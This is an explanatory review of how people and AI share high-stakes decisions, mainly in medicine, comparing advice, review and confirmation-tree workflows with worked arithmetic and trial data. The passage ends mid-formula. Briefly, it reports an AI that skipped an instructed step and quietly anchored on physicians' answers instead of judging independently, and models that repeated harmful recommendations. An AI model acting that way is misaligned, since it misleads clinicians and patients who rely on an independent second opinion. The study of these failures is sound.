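# Dividing High-Consequence Decisions Between People and AI: Advice, Review, Co-generation and Delegation

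## Ways to divide a decision, and how to judge them

A person and an AI system can share a decision in several ways. In medicine, software may mark a suspicious scan before a radiologist opens it, or check the radiologist's conclusion afterwards. In software development, AI agents write code and engineers review it. Air-defence crews supervise systems that can engage a target on their own. These arrangements differ in the order of the work, what each party sees and who makes the final decision. These differences affect which mistakes are caught, which new mistakes arise, how many options are considered and how much skilled time the work takes.

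### Five arrangements

A dermatologist and an AI system might examine the same photograph of a mole, which is either a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless nevus. They can divide the work as follows.

- In an advisory structure, the AI gives a recommendation and a person makes the decision. The screen shows "melanoma, 85%". The dermatologist weighs this with everything else she knows about the patient and records her own diagnosis.
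- In human review, the AI proposes a decision or draft and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. The system fills in the diagnosis, and the dermatologist signs it or alters it.
- In AI review, a person decides or drafts first and the AI looks for errors. The dermatologist records "nevus", the AI flags the entry, and she looks again.
- In co-generation, a person and an AI both produce options or text, building on each other's contributions. The dermatologist lists three possible diagnoses, the AI adds two more and a test that would separate them, and she reworks the list.
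- In delegation, the AI handles some cases or tasks itself, and people check less, check later or keep only a veto. The AI clears the moles it rates as plainly harmless and the dermatologist sees the rest.

Advice and human review can look identical on a screen, but advice requires more of the person. A hurried dermatologist who receives advice still has to write down a diagnosis, whereas under human review a quick signature is enough. Clinics can also combine arrangements, for example by delegating the clear cases and using advice for the others, or by collecting two separate judgments and asking a second person to settle disagreements.

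### Reliance, anchoring and the measures of error

Over-reliance means accepting incorrect AI output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. The dermatologist over-relies when she signs off a melanoma that the AI has labelled a nevus, and under-relies when she overrules a correct warning. The same tool can produce both errors in the same clinic. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 recent works, reports that confident users tend to reject correct advice, while users with little confidence are more likely to accept incorrect advice.

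Anchoring means favouring an answer because one saw it first. It can cause over-reliance, and it can affect either party. For example, an AI system that receives the dermatologist's note "looks benign" along with the photograph may lean towards "nevus". An independent judgment, made without seeing the other party's answer, avoids this anchoring.

Human and machine judgments can be linked even when neither has seen the other's answer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that they may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions. For example, a dermatologist and an AI system that learned from similar pictures can miss the same unusual melanoma.

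Two measures describe how well a person or machine detects problems. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a reader detects. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that a reader passes. Suppose 200 moles include 20 melanomas and 180 nevi, and the dermatologist identifies 16 of the melanomas and passes 162 of the nevi. Her sensitivity is 80% and her specificity is 90%. Accuracy alone would hide the difference between the two measures, because a reader who called all 200 moles harmless would be right in 90% of cases but miss every melanoma.

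### Why one baseline is not enough

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Many researchers call this synergy, and use "augmentation" for the weaker result in which the person does better with AI than without it.

Augmentation is often easy to achieve. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, note that many studies gave people advice from an AI that was already more accurate than they were. Participants could improve simply by following the AI every time. Unless law or ethics requires a person to take part, such a result doesn't show why one should. Evaluators therefore need to compare an arrangement with both the person alone and the AI alone.

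*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies both comparisons to published medical data. Some of the data came from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), a three-phase study in which dermatologists distinguished melanomas from nevi with support from a conventional AI system and from one that explained its diagnoses. The reanalysis covers 1,508 readings for each kind of support, where a reading is one clinician judging one case.

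Khosravi and Huo scored each answer with a Brier reward, 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of disease and y is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not. An answer of 80% for melanoma scores 0.96 if the mole is a melanoma and 0.36 if it is a nevus. With conventional AI support, the dermatologists scored 0.084 higher than they did alone but 0.021 lower than the AI alone. These are differences in Brier reward, not in the percentage of correct diagnoses.

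The gain over unaided dermatologists is clear, at nearly eight times its standard error, but the shortfall against the AI is less certain, at about 1.9 times. The gain was smaller (0.071) and the shortfall larger (0.033) with the explaining system. Explanations did help in a different reader study. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with a standard AI. That comparison is between two forms of AI support, so it doesn't show whether dermatologists using either one do better than the AI alone.

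Khosravi and Huo found the same order in four chest X-ray settings. In all six clinical settings, assisted clinicians scored above unaided clinicians and below the model. In two of the X-ray settings, the gain over unaided clinicians was too small to distinguish from zero. Some clinicians also judged the same case more than once and may have remembered it, which further weakens the data.

A person and an AI can also do better together than either does alone. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, Khosravi and Huo report pass rates of 0.67% for the AI agent alone, 18.89% for the person alone and 31.11% for the two together.

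An organisation that already uses a combined workflow doesn't see how the person or the AI would perform alone. It knows how the dermatologist performed with the AI, but to learn how she would have done without it, someone has to read the cases again unaided, which takes expert time. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Michelle Vaccaro, a researcher on human–AI collaboration, said that many organisations overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommended randomised tests of all three options.

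### The break-even rule for review

Whether review helps depends on more than how many mistakes the reviewer finds, because a reviewer can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Let e be the error rate of whoever decides first, c the share of those errors that review corrects, and w the share of correct answers that review spoils. After review the error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w.

This is lower than e only if the errors that review removes, e × c, exceed the errors it adds, (1 − e) × w. In human review, w measures under-reliance and, where there are only two possible answers, 1 − c measures over-reliance.

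**Example: the dermatologist reviews the AI**

The AI diagnoses 1,000 moles and makes 100 errors. The dermatologist reviews every diagnosis. She corrects half of the errors, which leaves 50, but she also changes 5% of the 900 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, which adds 45. The total is 95 errors, five fewer than the AI made alone.

Correct answers outnumber errors nine to one, so review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to correct a given error as to spoil a given correct answer. Here she is ten times as likely, so the margin is narrow. If a better AI made only 40 errors and the dermatologist corrected and spoiled answers at the same rates, she would correct 20 errors and spoil 48 correct answers, raising the total from 40 to 68. A useful review step can therefore become harmful if the AI improves and the procedure stays the same.

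**Example: the AI reviews the dermatologist**

Now the dermatologist goes first and makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases. The AI flags 140 of these errors and 80 of her 800 correct decisions, so it detects her errors with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. She reviews the 220 flagged cases, fixes 84 of the errors and wrongly changes 8 of the correct decisions. That leaves 200 − 84 + 8 = 124 errors.

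The dermatologist rarely changes a correct decision to a wrong one here, because that happens only if the AI raises a false alarm and she accepts it. The 56 errors that the AI flagged but she did not correct are a form of under-reliance.

| Arrangement | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left | Work for the dermatologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist alone | – | – | 200 | 1,000 readings |
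| AI alone | – | – | 100 | none |
| Dermatologist reviews AI | 50 | 45 | 95 | 1,000 reviews |
| AI reviews dermatologist | 84 | 8 | 124 | 1,000 readings and 220 second looks |

All of these numbers are hypothetical, and the ranking depends on them. If the dermatologist wrongly changed 10% of the AI's correct answers instead of 5%, human review would leave 140 errors and rank below AI review. If she fixed 120 of the flagged errors instead of 84, AI review would leave 88 errors and rank first.

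The example also shows a limit of the rule, which compares an arrangement only with whoever decided first. AI review easily passes that test, with 124 errors against 200, but it still leaves more errors than the AI alone.

How much a reviewer could correct depends on whether she and the AI err on the same cases. Suppose the dermatologist is wrong in 20% of cases and the AI in 10%, their errors are independent, and each mole has only two possible labels. In 1,000 cases, both are wrong 20 times and they disagree 260 times. The AI is right in 180 of the disagreements and the dermatologist in 80. Always deferring to the AI would therefore get her 180 of the 260 right, so to beat the AI alone she must choose correctly in more than 180, or about 69%. If the AI erred only on moles that she also misjudges, her own reading would give her no reason to correct any of its errors.

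The rule also counts every error as equally bad. A missed melanoma usually matters far more than an unnecessary biopsy, so a review that prevents 50 missed melanomas but adds 45 unnecessary biopsies does much more good than the net reduction of five errors suggests. In the preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) argue that people may be worth keeping in high-stakes work even where the AI is more accurate on average, if they reduce the number of rare but very serious errors. Average accuracy doesn't show whether they do, so this has to be measured separately. A single test also can't show whether reviewers lose skill over the years.

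### What the pooled experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the published version of that work, is the best-known attempt to apply both baselines across many studies. It draws on a search of three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and includes only those that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Nearly all of these studies predate today's AI systems, so the results are best read as a record of that period.

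Each result is expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The difference between decision tasks and creation tasks was statistically significant. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combination of person and AI performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, where participants produced open-ended content, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 effect sizes and was not significantly different from zero. This is not enough evidence to conclude that co-generation reliably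 produced complementarity.

The relative strength of the two parties mattered more. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination fell well short of it (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier set of experiments by Cabrera and others, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

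- For fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%.
- For pictures of birds, the AI alone was again 73% accurate, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%.

If the AI's answers are the starting point, the break-even rule shows that people introduced four more errors than they corrected for every 100 hotel reviews. For every 100 birds, they corrected 17 more errors than they introduced, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or 63%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but the accuracy figures do not test this hypothesis directly.

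Results varied enormously between experiments, which is one reason not to treat the average loss as a general law. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that the same meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction for studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The average is therefore informative about advice but provides very little evidence about AI review or delegation. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate subtasks in advance, and their positive result (g = 0.22) was far from statistically significant.

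Berger, Burton and colleagues object in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) that the experiments gave people little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. They recoded all 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. A typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. When participants received AI explanations without this feedback, the combination did worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but it rested on 24 effect sizes and its interval included zero.

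This is a plausible account of why explanations so often disappoint, since a dermatologist who never sees the biopsy result cannot learn which explanations to believe. The evidence is indirect because none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. The published version, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, calls for experiments that do.

A successor covering generative AI appeared in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *AutoAnalysis*). It pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and found the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Removing outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20, which was still significant.

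Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, came with a measurement of the AI alone. Most experiments on generative AI can therefore show that it helps people, but not whether adding people improves on the AI's performance alone.

The new analysis is an example of delegation. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. It also checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The authors consider their own checks too small to establish reliability, and warn that models from different companies may make similar errors.

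Vaccaro and colleagues found better results against both baselines when people and AI divided the labour, for instance by handling different subtasks. They present this link as a hypothesis for controlled experiments to test, because they did not correct for the number of comparisons they ran and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

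## AI advice before or after the physician's own diagnosis

A physician can read an AI system's opinion before forming her own view of a case or after writing down a diagnosis. Both are forms of advice, because she makes the final decision either way. Advice given after her diagnosis also resembles AI review, because the system can comment on what she wrote.

A physician who reads the AI's diagnosis before making her own can anchor on it. If she makes hers first, she may be unwilling to change it, and the AI can anchor on her diagnosis if it receives that along with the case.

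### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) compared AI advice given before and after physicians made their own diagnosis. The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Of these, 39 were residents, who are still in specialist training, and 31 were attendings, who have finished it.

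Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases (vignettes) based on real patients. For each case, the physician listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps, such as further tests. The AI was a version of GPT-4 customised with written instructions, without further training.

In the AI-first group, 27 physicians completed 108 cases as follows:

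1. The physician pasted the case into the system.
2. The AI listed five diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, and seven next steps.
3. The physician could question the AI about its answer and could also open a written comparison of its views with hers.
4. She wrote her answers.

In the AI-second group, 43 physicians completed 146 cases as follows:

1. The physician worked without AI, using conventional resources such as Google, PubMed or the clinical reference UpToDate, and wrote her answers.
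2. She pasted the case and her answers into the system.
3. The AI gave its own analysis, followed immediately by the comparison.
4. She could discuss the case with the AI, and then had to keep or revise her answers.

Everett and colleagues call the comparison a synthesis. The AI made a table listing each candidate diagnosis, whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed it, and brief comments on the evidence for and against it. Suppose the physician proposed pneumonia or heart failure, and the AI proposed pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. The table would show that both had proposed pneumonia, only the physician had proposed heart failure, and only the AI had proposed a clot.

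The synthesis was a standard step in the AI-second group but optional in the AI-first group, so the workflows differed in more than their order. The AI left out the synthesis in 10% of the AI-second cases, contrary to its instructions.

### Scores, revisions and time

Physicians who did not know the source of an answer graded it out of 19 marks.

| Source of the answers | Average score | Average time per case |
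|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% | not reported |
| Physicians with AI second | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Physicians with AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The AI-first group's lead of 3.0 percentage points over the AI-second group was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of order.

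The groups did differ on what Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions, the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). These decisions carry only four of the 19 marks, so the gap is about a third of a mark per case. The researchers also treated every case as a separate observation, although each physician contributed about four, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

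One explanation, hypothesized by Everett and colleagues, is that physicians are more easily persuaded by an AI's diagnosis before they have settled on their own. If the AI is usually right, being persuaded by it raises their scores.

The score for the AI alone is uncertain. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) gives 90% in its abstract and 87% in its results, in both the preprint and the published version. Both versions also give a median of 89.5%, so the abstract may quote a rounded median. The 87% figure is better for comparison because the results section reports it alongside the averages for the other groups. It is based on only 30 AI answers, five for each vignette. The AI had not ranked its seven next steps, so the researchers assumed that the first three were its top choices. On either figure, neither group of physicians scored higher than the AI alone, so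 the trial found no complementarity.

In the AI-second group, the researchers could compare each physician's answers before and after reading the AI's opinion. On the four marks for actionable decisions, scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These add up to 147, one more than the number of cases in the group.) The rises were also larger, adding 102 marks in total, while the falls took away 13. Eight cases went from zero to full marks, and the number of perfect scores rose from 61 to 88.

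The second opinion therefore easily met the break-even rule for review. The marks don't show how much harm a patient might have suffered in the 12 cases where the physician's answer got worse. Everett and colleagues say a safety assessment would need to estimate how often such harm occurs and how severe it is.

The AI-first group was 57 seconds faster per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Six physicians in the AI-second group had not followed the procedure in every case. Without them, that group's average rose to 723 seconds and the gap widened to 92 seconds, which was statistically significant. The paper gives no time for physicians working without AI, so the trial doesn't show how much time either form of advice adds or saves.

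### The missing control group

No group in the trial worked without AI from start to finish. The 75% score for conventional resources comes from the AI-second group's first answers, which those physicians gave before consulting the AI. They knew they could revise these answers, so they may have put less effort into them. The rise from 75% to 82% also includes any improvement they would have made by looking at the case again without AI.

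A later trial in kidney medicine suggests how much the choice of baseline can matter. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 with 97 participants, most of them nephrologists in France, who completed 556 case evaluations. According to TrialX's copy of the registry entry, *Reasoning Enrichment With Feedback From IA in NEphrology Trial*, participants in the AI group entered up to three diagnoses, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answer once. A separate, randomly assigned group worked without AI throughout.

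An answer counted as correct if any of its three diagnoses was right. The group without AI was right in 37.2% of cases. The AI group was right in 25.4% of cases before seeing the suggestions and 57.5% afterwards. Its final accuracy was 32 percentage points higher than its initial accuracy, but only 20 points higher than that of the group without AI.

Chance may explain part of the AI group's low starting score, but the group may also have put less effort into answers they knew they could change. If the physicians in the earlier trial did the same, 75% understates how well they could do without AI, and the benefit of both workflows is smaller than it appears.

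Another limitation is that the trial used vignettes, which summarize the history, examination findings and test results. A physician in a clinic has to gather this information herself and decide which tests to order. Everett and colleagues add that language models often train on similar texts, so they may perform better on vignettes than with real patients. They describe the trial as exploratory for these reasons.

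They also credit their customised design for the improvement in scores, because an earlier trial with the same vignettes found no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot. But the two trials recruited different physicians, and 32% of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. Greater familiarity with it could account for part of the improvement.

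### When the AI sees the physician's answer

In the AI-second workflow, the physician submitted her answers together with the case. The researchers told the AI to complete an independent analysis before considering her answers. The team member who ran the sessions noticed signs in the transcripts that the AI was not doing this, so the researchers checked.

In 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette, the AI's list contained all three of a physician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI had not seen the physician's answers and 48% of the time when it had. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. A physician and an AI may reach the same conclusions separately, but such agreement should be equally common in both groups.

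The check covered only two of the six vignettes, and the researchers designed it after seeing the transcripts. A larger follow-up had similar results. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran cases from the trial through a related model, GPT-4o. The AI and the physician shared at least three diagnoses in 8.3% of simulations when the AI saw only the case, and in 79.4% when it also saw the physician's reasoning.

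A second opinion is useful mainly because it can differ from the first when the first is wrong. If an AI shifts its answer towards the physician's, it contradicts fewer of her mistakes, and its agreement is weaker evidence that she is right.

**Example: an AI that copies half of its answers**

A physician diagnoses 200 patients and is right in 140 cases. An AI that has not seen her answers agrees with her in 112 of those cases. In the 60 cases where she is wrong, it makes the same mistake 6 times. So the two agree in 118 cases, and she is right in 112 of them, or 95%.

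Now suppose the AI sees her answers and copies half of them, whether right or wrong. It agrees with 126 of her correct answers and 33 of her mistakes, so when the two agree, she is right only 79% of the time. The AI contradicts 27 of her mistakes instead of 54, which gives her half as many chances to correct herself. If she doesn't know that the AI copies her, she will also be too confident in the 33 mistakes it appears to confirm.

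These numbers are hypothetical, and copying in real systems is not always harmful. In the trial, the AI listed five diagnoses, so it could include all three of the physician's and still add two of its own. Her answer could also improve the AI's final advice if it contained something the AI would otherwise have missed.

Lopez and colleagues tested both possibilities on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using 21 configurations of eight AI models. When the physician's notes included the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often than when they worked alone. Part of this gain came from the models repeating the notes. When the notes omitted the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 5.4 points less often on average.

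The loss varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting lost none. Expert raters judged some of the next steps suggested in the notes capable of causing severe harm. GPT-4o repeated 90% of these steps, and Gemini 3 Pro still repeated 31%. A model can therefore keep the right diagnosis on its list and still pass on a dangerous recommendation from the physician.

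When Lopez and colleagues told three models that the physician was uncertain, the models recovered the diagnostic accuracy they had lost to misleading notes. A more direct remedy is to withhold the physician's diagnosis until the AI has produced its own. Software can do this by sending the AI only the case and adding the physician's diagnosis when it is time to compare the two. A clinic can also keep the two diagnoses separate throughout and have a second person compare them.

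### Radiologists who answered first

Withholding the physician's answer from the AI keeps the AI's opinion independent, but doesn't ensure that the physician will use that opinion well. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied how 19 veterinary radiologists used an image-analysis system that predates today's language models. The radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and displayed a red flag if the score was 60% or higher.

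Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their answers before seeing the AI's output and could then revise them. To decide which findings were present, the researchers used the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had examined the same images earlier.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. This difference was significant only at the lenient 10% level the researchers had chosen. They also compared findings just below and just above the 60% confidence threshold, where the AI's confidence is nearly the same but only those above are flagged. Crossing the threshold raised the chance that a radiologist would report the finding by an estimated 24 percentage points when the AI's output was visible from the start, and by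 11 points when the radiologist had answered first. The flag therefore seems to have had more influence on radiologists who saw it from the start.

Agreement with the AI is helpful only if the AI is right. For findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, and for which the reference answers are therefore most reliable, Fogliato and colleagues report these accuracy rates:

| Order | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
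|---|---|---|
| AI shown with the X-ray | 96% | 62% |
| Radiologist answers first | 94% | 66% |

Answering before seeing the AI's output was associated with accuracy two percentage points lower when the AI was right and four points higher when it was wrong. With so few radiologists, either difference could be due to chance. If these figures are correct, showing the AI's output immediately would produce more correct answers overall whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

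Across all findings, accuracy was 91% for radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately, 90% for those who answered first and 94% for the AI alone. Answering first may have brought no overall gain because this AI was so accurate that anchoring on its output would usually lead a radiologist to the correct answer. For findings that needed immediate care, the order made little difference to how often radiologists agreed with the AI's flags (67% and 65%).

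Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output almost never changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, equal to about 5% of the answers on which they initially disagreed with the AI. They were also less likely to say they would want a second opinion if they met the same case at work. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they said they would want one 6% of the time, compared with 11% for radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately. For critical findings, the figures were 9% and 22%.

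These estimates are imprecise, and some radiologists never asked a colleague to look. But if the pattern is real, answering before seeing the AI's advice weakens a useful safeguard. Disagreement with an AI is a good reason for a radiologist to ask a colleague to look, and the radiologists who had already recorded their answers asked less often.

Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first did not take noticeably longer. But the radiologists who answered first found the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and rated its effect on their speed much lower.

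### Why a first answer helps and hinders

A physician who records her diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and has a reason to check the evidence if they differ. If she sees the AI's diagnosis first, she may never work out an alternative, so a mistake is harder to notice.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, supports this explanation. Participants who made their own judgment first were less likely to reproduce a misleading AI recommendation. The advantage appeared mainly when the AI was wrong, as we would expect if answering first protects against over-reliance.

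The same recorded answer can make correct advice harder to accept. Fogliato and colleagues point out that changing the answer means reopening an analysis the person considered finished, and they cite psychological research on how reluctant people are to reverse a decision. Professional pride may add to this reluctance. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced physiatrists (specialists in rehabilitation medicine), argues that late AI advice makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten the identity of senior experts, whose credibility depends on their independent judgment.

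In the nephrology trial, participants rarely over-relied on GPT-5 but often under-relied on it. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the participant saw an incorrect suggestion. But participants corrected only 85 of the 178 initially wrong answers for which GPT-5 had suggested the correct diagnosis. The other 93 help explain why the AI group finished at 57.5% while GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. Since no group saw the suggestions first, the trial can't show how much of this under-reliance came from having participants answer first.

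Other studies have reached different conclusions about which order is better. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians did better when they considered AI output alongside their own assessment than when work passed from one to the other in sequence. This finding is only loosely comparable with the two trials, because a sequential hand-off is not necessarily the same as answering first and then revising.

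By contrast, *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* describes an experiment in which physicians diagnosed best when they received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis, and worst when they received none. Physicians who diagnosed first examined the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect. They also benefited more from good advice that contradicted them, the opposite of what happened with the veterinary radiologists.

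The way people handled the advice may explain the difference. The physicians in that experiment thought aloud and engaged actively with the AI's reasoning. The radiologists saw a flag and a confidence score without any reasons, and often spent little time on them. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, where the AI explained its disagreements, all 14 physicians in the AI-second group who asked it no further questions still changed something in their answers. No experiment has varied the order and the explanation separately, but these results suggest that a physician who answers first is more likely to use a second opinion if it includes reasons to reconsider.

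## Separate judgments with a second person to settle disagreements

A physician who records her own diagnosis and then reads the AI's still has to choose between them, and one of the two is her own work. A clinic can give that choice to a colleague instead. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call this arrangement the hybrid confirmation tree. An earlier paper, *Confirmation trees*, proposed it in 2023. It has three steps:

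1. A person and an AI system each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their shared answer becomes the decision.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer becomes the decision.

For example, a dermatologist looks at a photograph of a mole and records "nevus". The AI, which has not seen her answer, classifies the mole as a melanoma. A second dermatologist examines the photograph and records "melanoma", which becomes the diagnosis. If the AI had also answered "nevus", no one else would have examined the photograph.

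When there are only two possible answers, the tree works like a majority vote among two people and an AI, except that the second person votes only if the first person and the AI disagree. At least one person always supports the final decision. As in AI review, a disagreement marks the first dermatologist's answer for another look, but here the second dermatologist takes that look. Both dermatologists only have to be good at judging moles, not at working out when to trust the AI.

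### The comparison with AI advice

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with AI advice on 10 datasets from earlier experiments, which contain 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. In some of the experiments, people saw the AI's advice from the start, and in others they saw it only after they had answered.

The researchers simulated the tree after the experiments, using answers that participants had given without AI. For each case, they took every ordered pair of participants, treated one as the first judge and the other as the tie-breaker, and checked whether the tree would have reached the right answer. Five people who judged the same photograph would provide 20 pairs.

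The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The figures below come from the study's statistical model, so they differ slightly from that range.

| Task | Gain over AI advice, in percentage points (95% interval) | People needed per case |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine or fake hotel reviews | 6.7 (3.0 to 10.3) | 1.49 |
| Criminal rearrest | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) | 1.38 |
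| Skin cancer, 24 images | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 1.35 |
| Deepfake videos | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) | 1.42 |
| Melanoma or nevus, 196 images | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 1.33 |
| True or false news headlines | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) | 1.48 |
| Colonoscopy lesions, expert endoscopists | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 1.20 |
| Positive or negative book reviews | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 1.22 |
| Colonoscopy lesions, non-experts | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 1.25 |
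| Positive or negative beer reviews | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) | 1.30 |

The last column shows how often the tree needed a tie-breaker, from 20% of cases for expert endoscopists to 49% for hotel reviews.

The result has the same direction in all ten datasets, but in four of them the interval includes zero. Across all the data, the researchers estimate a gain of 4.5 points (3.7 to 5.3). The rearrest data make up 1,983 of the 3,220 cases and show one of the largest gains, which may raise this estimate. A simple average of the ten gains is 3.4 points. The tree had higher sensitivity than advice in every dataset, but higher specificity in only half.

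Four of the datasets also included conditions in which the AI explained its answers. These 16 conditions added 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. Berger and colleagues report that the tree was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three.

Most of the 11 wins are weak evidence. A comparison counted as a win if a gain of more than one percentage point was more likely than not, and in seven of them the 95% interval includes zero. In three others, participants judging hotel reviews saw highlighted words or example reviews but not the AI's answer, so those comparisons don't test advice. The remaining win, from the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, is more informative. In that study, explained advice was no better than plain advice, and the tree beat it by about 3 points (0.5 to 4.7).

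All three losses came from the hotel reviews, in conditions that did show the AI's answer. The tree was 6.0 points behind when participants also learned how accurate the AI was, and about 4 points behind when a heatmap marked the words that had influenced it. It was 1.2 points behind when participants saw similar reviews as examples, a difference that could be due to chance. Unaided participants recognised fake reviews only 51% of the time, so asking one of them to settle a disagreement was little better than guessing. The AI was right 87% of the time, and participants who knew this had good reason to follow it.

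### How each method settles a disagreement

People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases, averaged across the ten datasets. The two methods handled these cases very differently:

| Who decides after a disagreement | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, in the tree | 71% | 47% |

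People who received advice usually kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. This under-reliance made them miss many correct answers, but it also kept them from over-relying on the AI when it was wrong. The tie-breaker had no earlier answer to defend and sided with the AI much more often.

The tree did better because opposing advice was more often right than wrong, at 21% of all cases against 13%. Multiplying these averages roughly accounts for the difference. The tree gained 21% × (71% − 34%), or 7.8 points, when the AI was right, and lost 13% × (80% − 47%), or 4.3 points, when it was wrong. The net gain of 3.5 points is close to the average in the data.

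The advice figures are partly estimates. In four datasets, different people worked with and without AI, so the researchers could not compare a person's answers before and after advice. They instead inferred how often people had accepted advice from the difference between the two groups.

When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 percentage points less accurate than people with advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people without AI, including cases with no disagreement. When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice. Since the AI was right in 77% of cases, the gains outweighed the losses. This calculation again counts every error equally, so a clinic would also need to compare the two methods on missed melanomas and other dangerous errors.

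### The accuracy formulas

Berger and colleagues describe both methods with simple formulas for tasks with two possible answers. They need four quantities:

- h is the probability that a person working alone is right.
- a is the probability that the AI is right.
- u is the share of correct opposing advice that a person adopts.
- v is the share of wrong opposing advice that a person adopts.

Opposing advice means advice that contradicts the person's own first answer. The accuracy of the tree is

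h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h.

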